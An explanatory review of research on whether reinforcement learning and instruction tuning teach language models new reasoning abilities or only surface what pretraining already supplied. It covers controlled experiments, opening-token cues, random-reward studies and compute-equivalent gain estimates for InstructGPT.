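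Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in this range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the base model's pass@128 was close to zero. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised that score by as much as 42 points. Rewards stagnated when the RL training problems were much easier or much harder than that.

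The researchers then held the RL stage fixed and varied how many of the harder problems pretraining included. When these made up 20% of the pretraining data, RL raised pass@128 on the 15-to-20-operation problems by more than 22 points. As pretraining covered more of them, the final scores improved but RL added less. Rewards also rose little when pretraining had included almost none of these problems. So the same RL run can look like it surfaces an existing ability or teaches a new one, depending on the pretraining data.

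Another experiment shows that RL may need only a little relevant pretraining data. In pretraining, the model saw zoo problems of every length but only two-operation problems about schools. When school problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to produce longer solutions about schools. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. But 1% was still 100 million tokens, and the zoo problems had already taught the model the same kinds of reasoning and how to chain steps into longer solutions. RL combined this with what the model had learned from the short school problems.

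Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared mid-training with RL at equal compute, counting six attempts at one RL problem as equivalent to 20,480 tokens of mid-training. At one fixed compute budget, a mixture of the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A little RL after plenty of mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems benefited from much more RL. With larger compute budgets, RL alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Extra supervised examples couldn't fully replace RL, at least in this small model.

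This is the best published evidence that RL can extend what a model solves beyond its pretraining, because the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen. It doesn't show that the model learned a new kind of reasoning, though. The harder problems need the same arithmetic in longer chains, so much of the improvement might come from making fewer mistakes at each step.

### Knowing every component

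Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tries to predict from two measurements of the model what RL will do. One is full-solution support, measured as pass@k at the largest feasible number of attempts. The other is primitive coverage, which tests whether the model can carry out each step when someone tells it which step to take. If $q_j(x)$ is the success rate on step $j$ of problem $x$, coverage is that of the weakest step:

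$$c(x)=\min_j q_j(x).$$

When both measurements are high, the model is in Qu's amplification regime, and RL should mostly make existing solutions more likely. When the model can do every step but almost never completes a solution, it is composition-limited. When it also can't do some of the steps, it is acquisition-limited and probably needs other training first. If a model solves problems but fails the tests of their supposed steps, the researcher may have broken the task down wrongly, or the model may be using a shortcut.

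Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry, so F followed by G turns 47120 into 71204 and then 01204. Three small models learned F alone or both operations, and some also trained on 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two. All three then went through the same RL procedure. The table shows pass@64 on 150 unseen problems for two of the models.

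| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B before RL (%) | Qwen3-1.7B after RL (%) | Gemma 3 1B before RL (%) | Gemma 3 1B after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 3.3 | 37.6 | 2.0 | 24.2 |
| F and G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 18.0 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 99.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 89.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 99.8 |

After learning F and G separately, every model performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the problems that combined them. RL didn't help either Qwen model, because neither ever found a complete solution that RL could reward. Adding a hundred mixed examples was enough for RL to help.

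Gemma seems to be an exception. It had no successes in 9,600 attempts on the test problems before RL and a pass@64 of 50% afterward. But Qu found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. Without checking the training problems, one would have concluded that RL created the ability from nothing. Still, so few successes show that the ability was "already there" only under a very generous definition of having an ability.

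The experiment is much stronger evidence that full-solution support matters than that primitive coverage does. Models trained on F and 300 mixed examples learned to use G inside complete solutions while still scoring 0 or 1% on G alone, and they improved a good deal under RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that coverage predicts anything beyond what support already predicts. Still, the results offer an explanation for the disagreement between Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve*. The first-stage string model solved some pairs before RL, so it had successes to learn from.

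### Longer runs, curricula and earlier starts

Claims that RL extends what a model can solve are harder to assess on more ordinary tasks. ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used unusually long training, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite its gains on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base model did poorly. Long runs can reveal changes that short ones miss. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), for example, a 4B model learned to write programs that simulate objects in moving or rotating boxes, and its success rate on the training problems jumped after about 200 steps. The skills transferred to new combinations, but success stayed near zero on kinds of motion that needed a different approach. But more steps alone aren't enough. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiment, extra passes over the same problems lowered pass@256.

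*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* has the largest reported gains on standard benchmarks. Its method samples 256 answers to each training problem, picks ten problems that the model rarely solves and ten that it just fails to solve, and fine-tunes the model on solutions written in the style of a careful teacher. It then applies RL, and the cycle runs three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed every attempt, 226 became solvable. The trained models also failed 38 cases that their starting models had solved, so the total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350.

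The starting scores look too low, which makes the gains difficult to interpret. Qwen3-8B solved only 23% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12% of the 2025 ones in 256 attempts. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Base solved 62% of four years of AIME problems in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' tests. Differences between the models and problem sets may explain part of that gap, but the set-up probably understated what some starting models could do. Ordinary RLVR also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 to 37%, more than the curriculum's 33%. The method may well work, but the improvement mixes new ability with ability that the first measurement missed.

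Another approach starts RL much earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to intermediate checkpoints. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose. When supervised tuning on the same questions came first, pass@32 rose during that tuning and then fell slightly during RL. They suggest that the narrowing others have blamed on RL happens because the model has already seen the solutions during supervised tuning.

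This is good evidence that the effect of RL depends on the earlier training, but 32 attempts are far too few to show that the model could not already solve the problems. A model that solved each problem on 2% of attempts would still leave 52% of them unsolved after 32 attempts. The headline figures also exclude some runs from the earliest checkpoints that failed to improve.

Early RL worked less well on harder problems, where Bansal and colleagues found that changing the pretraining data increased the gain from RL more than using a larger model did. A 4B model pretrained on the same data as the 1B model started with higher scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the 1B model's pretraining made its gain from RL substantially larger.

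### Reweighting, search and new information

Post-training seems to teach new abilities when it brings in new information or searches for solutions the model didn't have, and to surface existing ones when it only reweights what the model already does. This distinction fits the evidence better than one between supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, since either method can do both.

Rejection fine-tuning is supervised but uses only the model's own correct responses, so it mostly reweights what the model can already produce. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions uses the same loss but can introduce methods the student would never have found, as distillation did in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The curriculum method combines RL with a few dozen such solutions, so its gains don't show what RL can discover alone. Yuan and colleagues' first stage also used the model's own solutions, but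 it added the link between each meaningless name and its function, which the model could not have found through any amount of sampling.

Reinforcement learning becomes a search when the model's attempts change as it learns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 50 chance of getting every two steps of a problem right. It then solves two-step problems once in 50 attempts, four-step problems once in 2,500, and eight-step problems once in 6.25 million. Training with 16 attempts per problem will often find two-step solutions but almost never eight-step ones. Once the model solves two-step problems 95% of the time, it should solve four-step problems about 90% of the time and eight-step problems about 81% of the time. Each update only made a sampled response more or less likely, but the trained model solves problems that the original could not feasibly have solved.

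The division is therefore a matter of degree, since a search can consist of many rounds of reweighting. It also leaves open how much of the improvement to attribute to the checker. A program that marks answers right or wrong adds little information per attempt, but over millions of attempts it determines which of the model's attempts training reinforces. The division does correctly imply that a single round of selection from a fixed model will add little, whatever the method is called. A long run on gradually harder problems can add much more.

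### How far this applies to instruction tuning and RLHF

These experiments mostly used small models, from 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all of them rewarded answers that a program could check. Several also constrained the model less than RLHF normally does. Yuan and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, and Wang and colleagues left it out of the training objective, whereas InstructGPT's objective included it. Evidence that RL can build longer chains of reasoning without the penalty is therefore only weak evidence that RLHF, which is designed to keep the model close to its starting point, can do the same.

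When every attempt at a problem fails, a preference model can still rank the failures, whereas a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score. This is one advantage of RLHF, because a model could in principle use such rankings to work towards an answer it has never produced. This only works if the ranking rewards real progress, and raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy attempt on the right track, as they did with the imitations of ChatGPT.

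Yuan and colleagues' first stage is more relevant to instruction tuning. It shows that supervised examples can teach a model something absent from pretraining, but it took about 4,600 examples per function, and most of the functions were familiar operations under new names. General instruction datasets rarely include that many examples of any one skill. Supervised examples of combined skills may also teach less than they appear to. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1B Llama model fine-tuned directly on combined problems scored 10% on the hardest generalisation test, while one that learned the separate skills first and was then trained with RL scored 37%.

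The three-part test is hard to apply to the gains that made InstructGPT popular, because helpfulness is a matter of degree. When the answer is a string that is either right or wrong, a researcher can count complete solutions before and after training. But a base model that writes a mediocre reply has already partly succeeded at being helpful.

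## Base models that have already seen instructions and worked reasoning

Many of the base models in recent experiments had trained on instructions and step-by-step solutions as well as plain web text, and much of that instructional material came from models that had already been through post-training. So even when a base model clearly has an ability, that ability may not have come from plain web text and scale.

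### What Olmo 3 read before tuning

The published recipe for Olmo 3 shows how much of this material a base model can be trained on. Ettinger and colleagues report using 100 billion tokens for mid-training. About 8.3 billion are synthetic reasoning, including traces from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron. Another 6.1 billion are instruction data, with 5 billion from FLAN and 1.1 billion from the supervised tuning set for Tülu 3. The base model has therefore already trained on data that another recipe uses for instruction tuning.

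Together, these sources make up only 14% of mid-training and about 0.2% of all the tokens the base model saw, but they contain about 19,000 times as many tokens as LIMA's training set. If a thousand examples were enough to turn such a model into a good assistant, we could infer little from that about what the model had learned from web text.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, or training on another model's reasoning traces, can add solutions that a base model lacked. In Olmo 3, some distillation from QwQ and Gemini happened before the base model was finished. A pass@k test run afterwards counts anything the model learned from them as the base model's own ability.

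The practice predates Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a specialised data mix, introduced late in base training, significantly improved OLMo 2's results on many benchmarks. Even if developers leave such data out, their web data may contain some, because people have been posting chatbot output online since late 2022. For a test of refusals in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues collected over a thousand documents from Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data with a paragraph beginning "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". People also write the first two phrases, but the third usually comes from a chatbot. This suggests that the training data included some chatbot output, but doesn't show how much.

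### Two tokens at the start of a response

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues tests how little it takes to get good reasoning from a base model of this kind. They fix the first two tokens of the response and let the model write the rest, with no change to its weights. For a problem $x$, the probability of an opening $c$ followed by a continuation $y$ is

$$p(c,y\mid x)=p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c).$$

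Training can raise accuracy by making a good opening more likely or by improving what the model writes after it. Giving the base model a good opening shows how good its continuations already are.

The researchers took the 20 openings that the model was most likely to produce on 30 training problems. They sampled 16 responses to each problem with each opening, then chose the opening whose final answers agreed with each other most, without checking whether the answers were right. For Olmo 3 7B, this method selected a period, a blank line, and "Okay". The period ends the last sentence of the prompt, which lacks one. For Qwen3-14B, it selected "Alright" followed by a comma.

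The table shows accuracy with a single attempt. The RL-trained versions started directly from the base models, with no instruction tuning in between.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 7B (%) | With opening (%) | After RL (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) | With opening (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
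| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On MATH500, two tokens improved Olmo's score as much as reinforcement learning did. On the harder AIME problems, they recovered only part of the gain from reinforcement learning, about half on AIME 2024 and 60% on AIME 2025.

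Olmo's starting score of 42% is low partly because the base model often didn't work through the problem. In a sample of 2,000 responses without a fixed opening, 56% began with a period and a single line break, and the model frequently went straight on to an answer. Only a quarter of those responses were right. Another 29% began with a blank line, nearly always followed by "Okay", and 72% of these were right. In one problem, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of the school, and the task is to find the total number of students. The model answered 1002 when its response opened with "Answer", but when it opened with "Okay", it reasoned for 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251.

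With 16 attempts per problem, Olmo solved 94.0% of MATH500 without the opening and 95.4% with it. The opening therefore made the model much more reliable on problems it could mostly solve already.

Reinforcement learning did much the same thing, raising the probability of the selected opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues then had either the base or the RL-trained Olmo model begin each response and the other finish it. Accuracy on MATH500 was 77.7% when the RL-trained model wrote the opening, but 43.7% when the base model did, barely above the 41.7% the base model scored alone. This is strong evidence that, on problems of this difficulty, this RL run mainly taught the model how to begin.

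### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

The word "Okay" helps Olmo with algebra, though nothing about the word itself explains why. It opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. To test whether the data caused this effect, Wang and colleagues edited the data and retrained the model.

They started from the last pretraining checkpoint and ran mid-training on a 10-billion-token version of the mix. Before a second run, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data. For a third, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a set of short questions and answers. The table gives each run's accuracy on MATH500. Each opening word follows a period and a blank line.

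| Opening word | Original data (%) | "Okay" became "chicken" (%) | "Question:" also became "Okay," (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Hmm | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

After the first edit, "Chicken" worked about as well as "Okay". Asked to factor an algebraic expression, the model trained on the original data continued "Chicken" with an invented problem about nuggets sold in sets of 6, 9 or 12. The model trained on the edited data wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved it. In ordinary sentences, this model still mostly used the word for a bird or food. After the second edit, "Okay" no longer worked and led the model to write an unrelated question.

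The effect of "Chicken" also persisted through the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training, after which its score was 76.9% with the edited data and 18.2% with the original. In SmolLM3, where reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the training tokens, the same kind of edit raised the score for "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. When traces made up 10% of the tokens, the score rose from 1.4% to 25.8%.

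Instructions can acquire their effect in the same way. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the data, the model scored 16.5% on MATH500 with the prompt "Think duck duck goose", up from 6.4%, and 14.9% with "Think step by step". So a prompt may get good reasoning from a base model because it contains phrases that the developer's data had paired with worked solutions.

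But mid-training can't be the whole explanation. "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data, although the model became extremely unlikely to produce it unprompted. It probably still worked because opening with "Okay" already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining, before the model had reached the mid-training traces. At that stage, the model's usual continuation was "Okay, so I'm not sure", which is how people think aloud on web forums, and perhaps how some chatbots do too. Mid-training also doesn't fully explain "Hmm", which worked as well as "Okay" despite opening only 13 of nearly 149,000 traces. The model must have treated the two words as similar without much direct training on "Hmm".

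The edits show that the choice of data determines which words set off reasoning. They don't show that mid-training taught the reasoning itself, because every version of the data kept the worked solutions. Comparing shorter and longer mid-training gives better evidence on that question. With "Okay" supplied as the opening both times, the model scored 31.9% after 10 billion tokens of the original mix and 75.4% after the full 100 billion. The extra 90 billion tokens are only about 1.5% of the number in pretraining. Because the opening was the same, a change in how the model begins can't easily explain the improvement. Some of the improvement may come from the training schedule, which lowers the size of the updates as mid-training proceeds and usually helps by itself. Some may also come from the mix's other content, which includes plenty of mathematics and code besides the traces.

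### Why another opening recovered only a third of the gain

When Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Base begin its responses with "Alright", it recovered only 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the researchers measured different things.

Zhang and colleagues tested AIME problems, which are much harder than MATH500. In Olmo's own results, the opening recovered all of the gain on MATH500 but about half on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 31,744 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192. Their trained model's responses averaged about 6,500 tokens, so the limit probably cut off a fair number of long attempts. But the limit also applied to the trained model, so it doesn't obviously explain why the opening recovered a smaller share.

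The two groups also reported different starting scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500, 71.1% for Zhang and colleagues and 54.9% for Wang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues had put each question in a chat format that ended with a marker for the start of the model's thinking. That format may already have provided some of the benefit of an opening phrase, leaving less for "Alright" to add. Wang and colleagues searched for an opening for the same base model and selected "To determine", which recovered about 81% of the MATH500 gain from their own RL run. Zhang and colleagues took "Alright" from their trained model's usual opening without searching for alternatives.

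The amount of reinforcement learning also matters, because the share of the gain that an opening recovers depends on how large the total gain is. Zhang and colleagues' training run used about 470,000 attempts at a broad set of hard problems. Wang and colleagues' runs used about 150,000 attempts at an easier set, each limited to 4,096 tokens. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher with their opening than after their RL training. A longer run on harder problems has more chance to teach something that no opening can supply. Neither group varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The results are compatible if openings account for most of what a short RL run adds on moderately hard problems, and for a minority of what a longer run adds on hard ones.

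### The same training on different base models

If the content of base training matters this much, the same reinforcement learning should affect models differently depending on that training. The opening-cue study by Wang and colleagues gives a first hint of this. They found no useful opening for Llama 3.1 8B. With their usual prompt, the grader could not extract an answer from 94% of the model's responses. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 18.7%, and every opening they tried lowered that score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers had continued its pretraining on mathematical text, scored 63.3% with no opening, and the best openings added only two or three points.

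*Echo Chamber* (2025) made this comparison in a more controlled way by pretraining models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on general mathematical text mixed with different proportions of several question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning then amplified one of the patterns in the pretraining mixture and suppressed the others. Someone who saw only the finished model might think reinforcement learning had invented a solution style that it had selected from the mixture. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K also improved scores on the harder MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on AIME, so it did more than select a format. The paper also warns that comparing open models can lead to false conclusions when their pretraining data is private.

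Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for the specific habits that make a difference. They identify four:

- **Verification** is checking a result.
- **Backtracking** is abandoning an approach that has failed.
- **Subgoal setting** is splitting a problem into smaller ones.
- **Backward chaining** is working from the desired answer towards the starting point.

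Models that showed these habits before reinforcement learning improved more during it. The researchers then used a small amount of fine-tuning to teach the habits to models that lacked them, and those models also made large gains. This intervention is better evidence that the habits matter than a correlation between model families, which differ in many other ways. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits a model already has, but a little fine-tuning was enough to supply them, so pretraining on huge amounts of web text isn't the only possible source.

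*OctoThinker* applies the same idea to mid-training. Its researchers observed that Qwen models respond well to reinforcement learning, while Llama models tend to give a final answer too early and then repeat themselves. They trained Llama models on 200 billion more tokens of selected, high-quality text, then split the training into three branches with short worked solutions, long ones or a mixture. This made Llama a suitable starting point for reinforcement learning. The architecture and parameter count stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. But the extra stage added compute as well as better data, and *OctoThinker* reports that longer mid-training led to better results after reinforcement learning. A fair test of the data would compare it with 200 billion more tokens of ordinary web text.

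These findings agree with Zhang, Neubig and Yue's small controlled model, in which the effect of RL depended on what pretraining had covered.

### Gains from random rewards

Surprising evidence about preparation comes from rewards unrelated to the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

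A random reward carries no information about which answers are right. If training with one still raises accuracy, the gain must come from something the model already had, which could be any of several things.

One possible explanation for Qwen's gains from random rewards is that it had memorised test questions. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. The gains also largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance. Random and incorrect rewards gave little or unstable improvement, and rewarding the opposite of correctness made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training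 with meaningless rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Other explanations concern the training itself. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, which limits how far each update can move a probability, favours responses the model already finds likely, such as solving problems with code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping is too weak to do this, and that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. It also notes that Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to prompt format, which can shift the starting score. For example, before any further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% on MATH500 in Karan and Du's tests and 63.3% in Wang and colleagues'. Part of a 21-point gain could therefore come from recovering from an unsuitable prompt.

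Contamination explains much of the original result, but random rewards can help even on problems that a model has never seen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from across OLMo 2 7B's base training, using newly generated problems in the style of GSM8K. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards had any real effect. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points from 13.5%.

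The eight runs behind that last average varied widely. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the others gained far less. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw little benefit for OLMo 2.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the mid-training checkpoint gained more only because it produced better responses to reward. They trained both checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the end-of-pretraining checkpoint, that checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points and the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5. When they came from the mid-training checkpoint, the end-of-pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9 and the mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7. The difference in gains therefore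 came partly from the models themselves and partly from the responses they trained on.

They also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs raised a later checkpoint's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they made the whole prompt random, no run scored above 23%. Choosing the best of 32 runs uses at most five bits of information about the right answers, which is too little to explain a 48-point gain on new problems, so the model must already have been close to solving them.

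The results with correct rewards are the best evidence here for plain pretraining. OLMo 2's pretraining data are mostly web text, and the same reinforcement learning went from useless to highly effective as the model trained on more of it. The starting score would not have shown this, since two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. However, 500 steps of training on right answers can teach new capabilities as well as surface existing ones, so not all of the 79.5 points can be credited to pretraining. The model's response to random rewards changed after mid-training had added only about 0.1% more tokens, which suggests that the choice of data caused that change.

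### A comparison that would separate data from scale

These results suggest that the choice of training data matters at least as much as its quantity, as did the gap between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 after training on LIMO's examples. But most of these comparisons are between finished models or successive checkpoints, which differ in several ways at once.

A cleaner experiment would train base models with and without the special data at equal compute. One group would get instructions and worked reasoning during mid-training. The other would get the same number of tokens of ordinary web text from before late 2022, so that very little chatbot output could slip in. Both would then go through identical tuning. If $S(C,\text{with})$ and $S(C,\text{without})$ are the final scores at pretraining compute $C$, the effect of the data is

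$$S(C,\text{with})-S(C,\text{without}),$$

and the effect of ten times more compute on plain text is

$$S(10C,\text{without})-S(C,\text{without}).$$

Training both kinds of model at several sizes would show whether the one trained on plain text catches up as models grow. If it does, scale can eventually replace the special data, and the extra compute needed measures how useful the data are. If it doesn't, the claim that pretraining taught the capability would be true only of pretraining that included such data. The evaluation should use new problems and search for a suitable prompt and opening for each model separately. A model that has never seen "Okay" before a worked solution may need a different cue, so using the same one for every model could make it look less able than it is.

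*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment close to this. Its researchers pretrained models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens, adding reasoning data of different quality and quantity at controlled stages. Their general corpus already contains selected mathematics and code, so even the models without the added data learned from more than plain web text. Because the models are all the same size, the experiment can measure the effect of the data but can't compare it with the effect of scale.

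Equalizing compute between the two groups would still leave out the compute used to train the models that wrote the reasoning. Olmo's QwQ traces come from a large model that Alibaba pretrained and then trained with reinforcement learning. A base model that learns from such traces benefits from compute that its own training budget doesn't include, so part of the gain from "better data" comes from another developer's scale and post-training.

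## From surfaced capability to credit for scale

Even when a base model clearly had an ability before tuning, it takes a further argument to credit scale with what the tuned model does. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The base model already had the capability.
2. The scale of pretraining produced that capability.
3. Tuning added little data, compute or information.
4. So the improvement that followed tuning belongs to scale.

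The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. The improvement is the difference between a model before and after tuning. Both versions have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, so neither parameter count nor pretraining can by itself explain the difference. A defender needs another premise, roughly that credit for an outcome goes to whatever supplied most of its ingredients. That premise is reasonable for knowledge but works less well for reliability, which is much of what users gained.

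### The premises under each sense of "already there"

If "already there" means teachable from a few examples, premise 1 is weak. A good chess player may learn a variant of the game in an afternoon without having known it beforehand. Premise 3 is true of the number of examples, but it leaves out the work of producing and choosing LIMO's 817 solutions. LIMO also casts some doubt on premise 2, because the same examples helped one 32B Qwen model far more than an earlier one of the same size.

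Premises 1 and 3 are strongest when a prompt alone brings out the capability, because nobody has changed the weights. Premise 2 is also plausible for factual knowledge, which seems to depend heavily on model size. If a large base model gives an obscure fact when prompted, a small one doesn't, and tuning only makes the large model state the fact in a tidy sentence, then scale deserves the credit for the fact. This is the best case for the argument, and it covers a good deal of what people ask chatbots.

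Premises 1 and 3 become the same claim if the test is how little information tuning has to add. A 545-byte program raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. This shows both that the ability was there and that little was added, so it can't be used as separate evidence for each premise. Premise 2 has some support, since larger Qwen models needed smaller adapters. But Llama models needed much bigger adapters than Qwen models did, so model size is only part of the explanation.

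Repeated sampling leaves the largest gap between premise 1 and the conclusion. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and the tuned model solves it 90 times, premise 1 covers the base model's one success but not the improvement of 89.

The premises do support the claim that pretraining was necessary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' models with random weights never scored above 1.1% on grade-school mathematics, whatever program the researchers added. Showing that the *scale* of pretraining was necessary also requires comparing different scales.

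The claim that scale is necessary fits the weak scaling hypothesis, which allows for other ingredients. But it doesn't establish that scale accounts for most of the capability, which is the other part of that hypothesis, and it doesn't support the strong form, in which scale is enough. The model in premise 1 had the scale and still didn't do what users wanted, so scale wasn't enough for that model. A defender of the strong form could reply that a much larger base model would need no tuning. That may be true, but none of the three premises is evidence for or against it.

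### InstructGPT as evidence for both sides

Labelers preferred outputs from the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those from the 175B GPT-3. This is a problem for anyone who argues that scale deserves the credit because tuning only surfaces what pretraining learned. If tuning only surfaces capability, the 1.3B model already had the capability before it was tuned, and GPT-3's extra parameters were neither necessary nor sufficient for producing what labelers preferred. If tuning instead taught the small model something new, the improvement is due to tuning. Either way, the step from 1.3B to 175B parameters does little to explain why labelers preferred the tuned small model.

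But tuning the large model should give a better model still, and Ouyang and colleagues' TruthfulQA scores support this. Their automatic grader rated 28.5% of the tuned 1.3B model's answers both true and informative, compared with 68.9% for the tuned 175B model. Without tuning, the same increase in size raised the score only from 19.3% to 25.1%. The grader overstated the gains from RLHF, but probably not by enough to account for the whole difference between these two increases.

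So a developer who can afford the large model should tune the large model. But even if the reply is right, it isn't enough to defend the strong form, because most of the benefit of size on this test appeared only after tuning.

### Compute-equivalent gain

One way to compare tuning with scale is to express both in units of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a technique for this purpose. Train a model with compute $C$, apply the technique, and measure the score. Then estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score:

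$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

A CEG of 5 means the technique helps as much as using five times the pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. Where they could, they found a small model with the technique that beat a larger one without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the CEG.

For GPT-3, this ratio depends only on the models' parameter counts. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, the count Zhang, Neubig and Yue use to compare mid-training with reinforcement learning, and every size of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest model therefore used $175/1.3\approx135$ times as much compute as the 1.3B one.

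Davidson and colleagues give InstructGPT a CEG of more than 3,900 for instruction following, more than 130 on some benchmarks, and no gain on many others. The 3,900 comes from the chart of labelers' preferences. By their reading, instruction tuning improved on a prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size did, and RLHF improved on instruction tuning by more than a 130-fold increase did. The factors match the ratios between 175B and 6B and between 175B and 1.3B. Multiplied together, they give

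$$30\times130=3{,}900.$$

A footnote to the same passage instead gives $4\times130=520$, where the 4 is presumably the rough size ratio between the 6B and 1.3B models. The choice of factor therefore changes the headline figure more than sevenfold.

Multiplying the two gains is also questionable. A compute budget 3,900 times that of the 1.3B model is about 29 times GPT-3's, and OpenAI had no GPT-3 model of that size to test. The calculation assumes that each technique adds its full gain when combined with the other, even at model sizes nobody measured. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when developers combine techniques. They also call the preference measure overly optimistic, because the reinforcement learning optimised for it directly. The direct comparison, in which the tuned 1.3B model beat the untuned 175B model, supports only a gain of "more than 130" times.

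Their reading of the same chart is that the few-shot prompt improved GPT-3 by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. The prompt changed no weights, so a CEG above 130 is compatible with pure surfacing. It shows that making GPT-3 bigger was a poor way to get it to follow instructions, but it can't show whether the method that used less compute taught the model anything.

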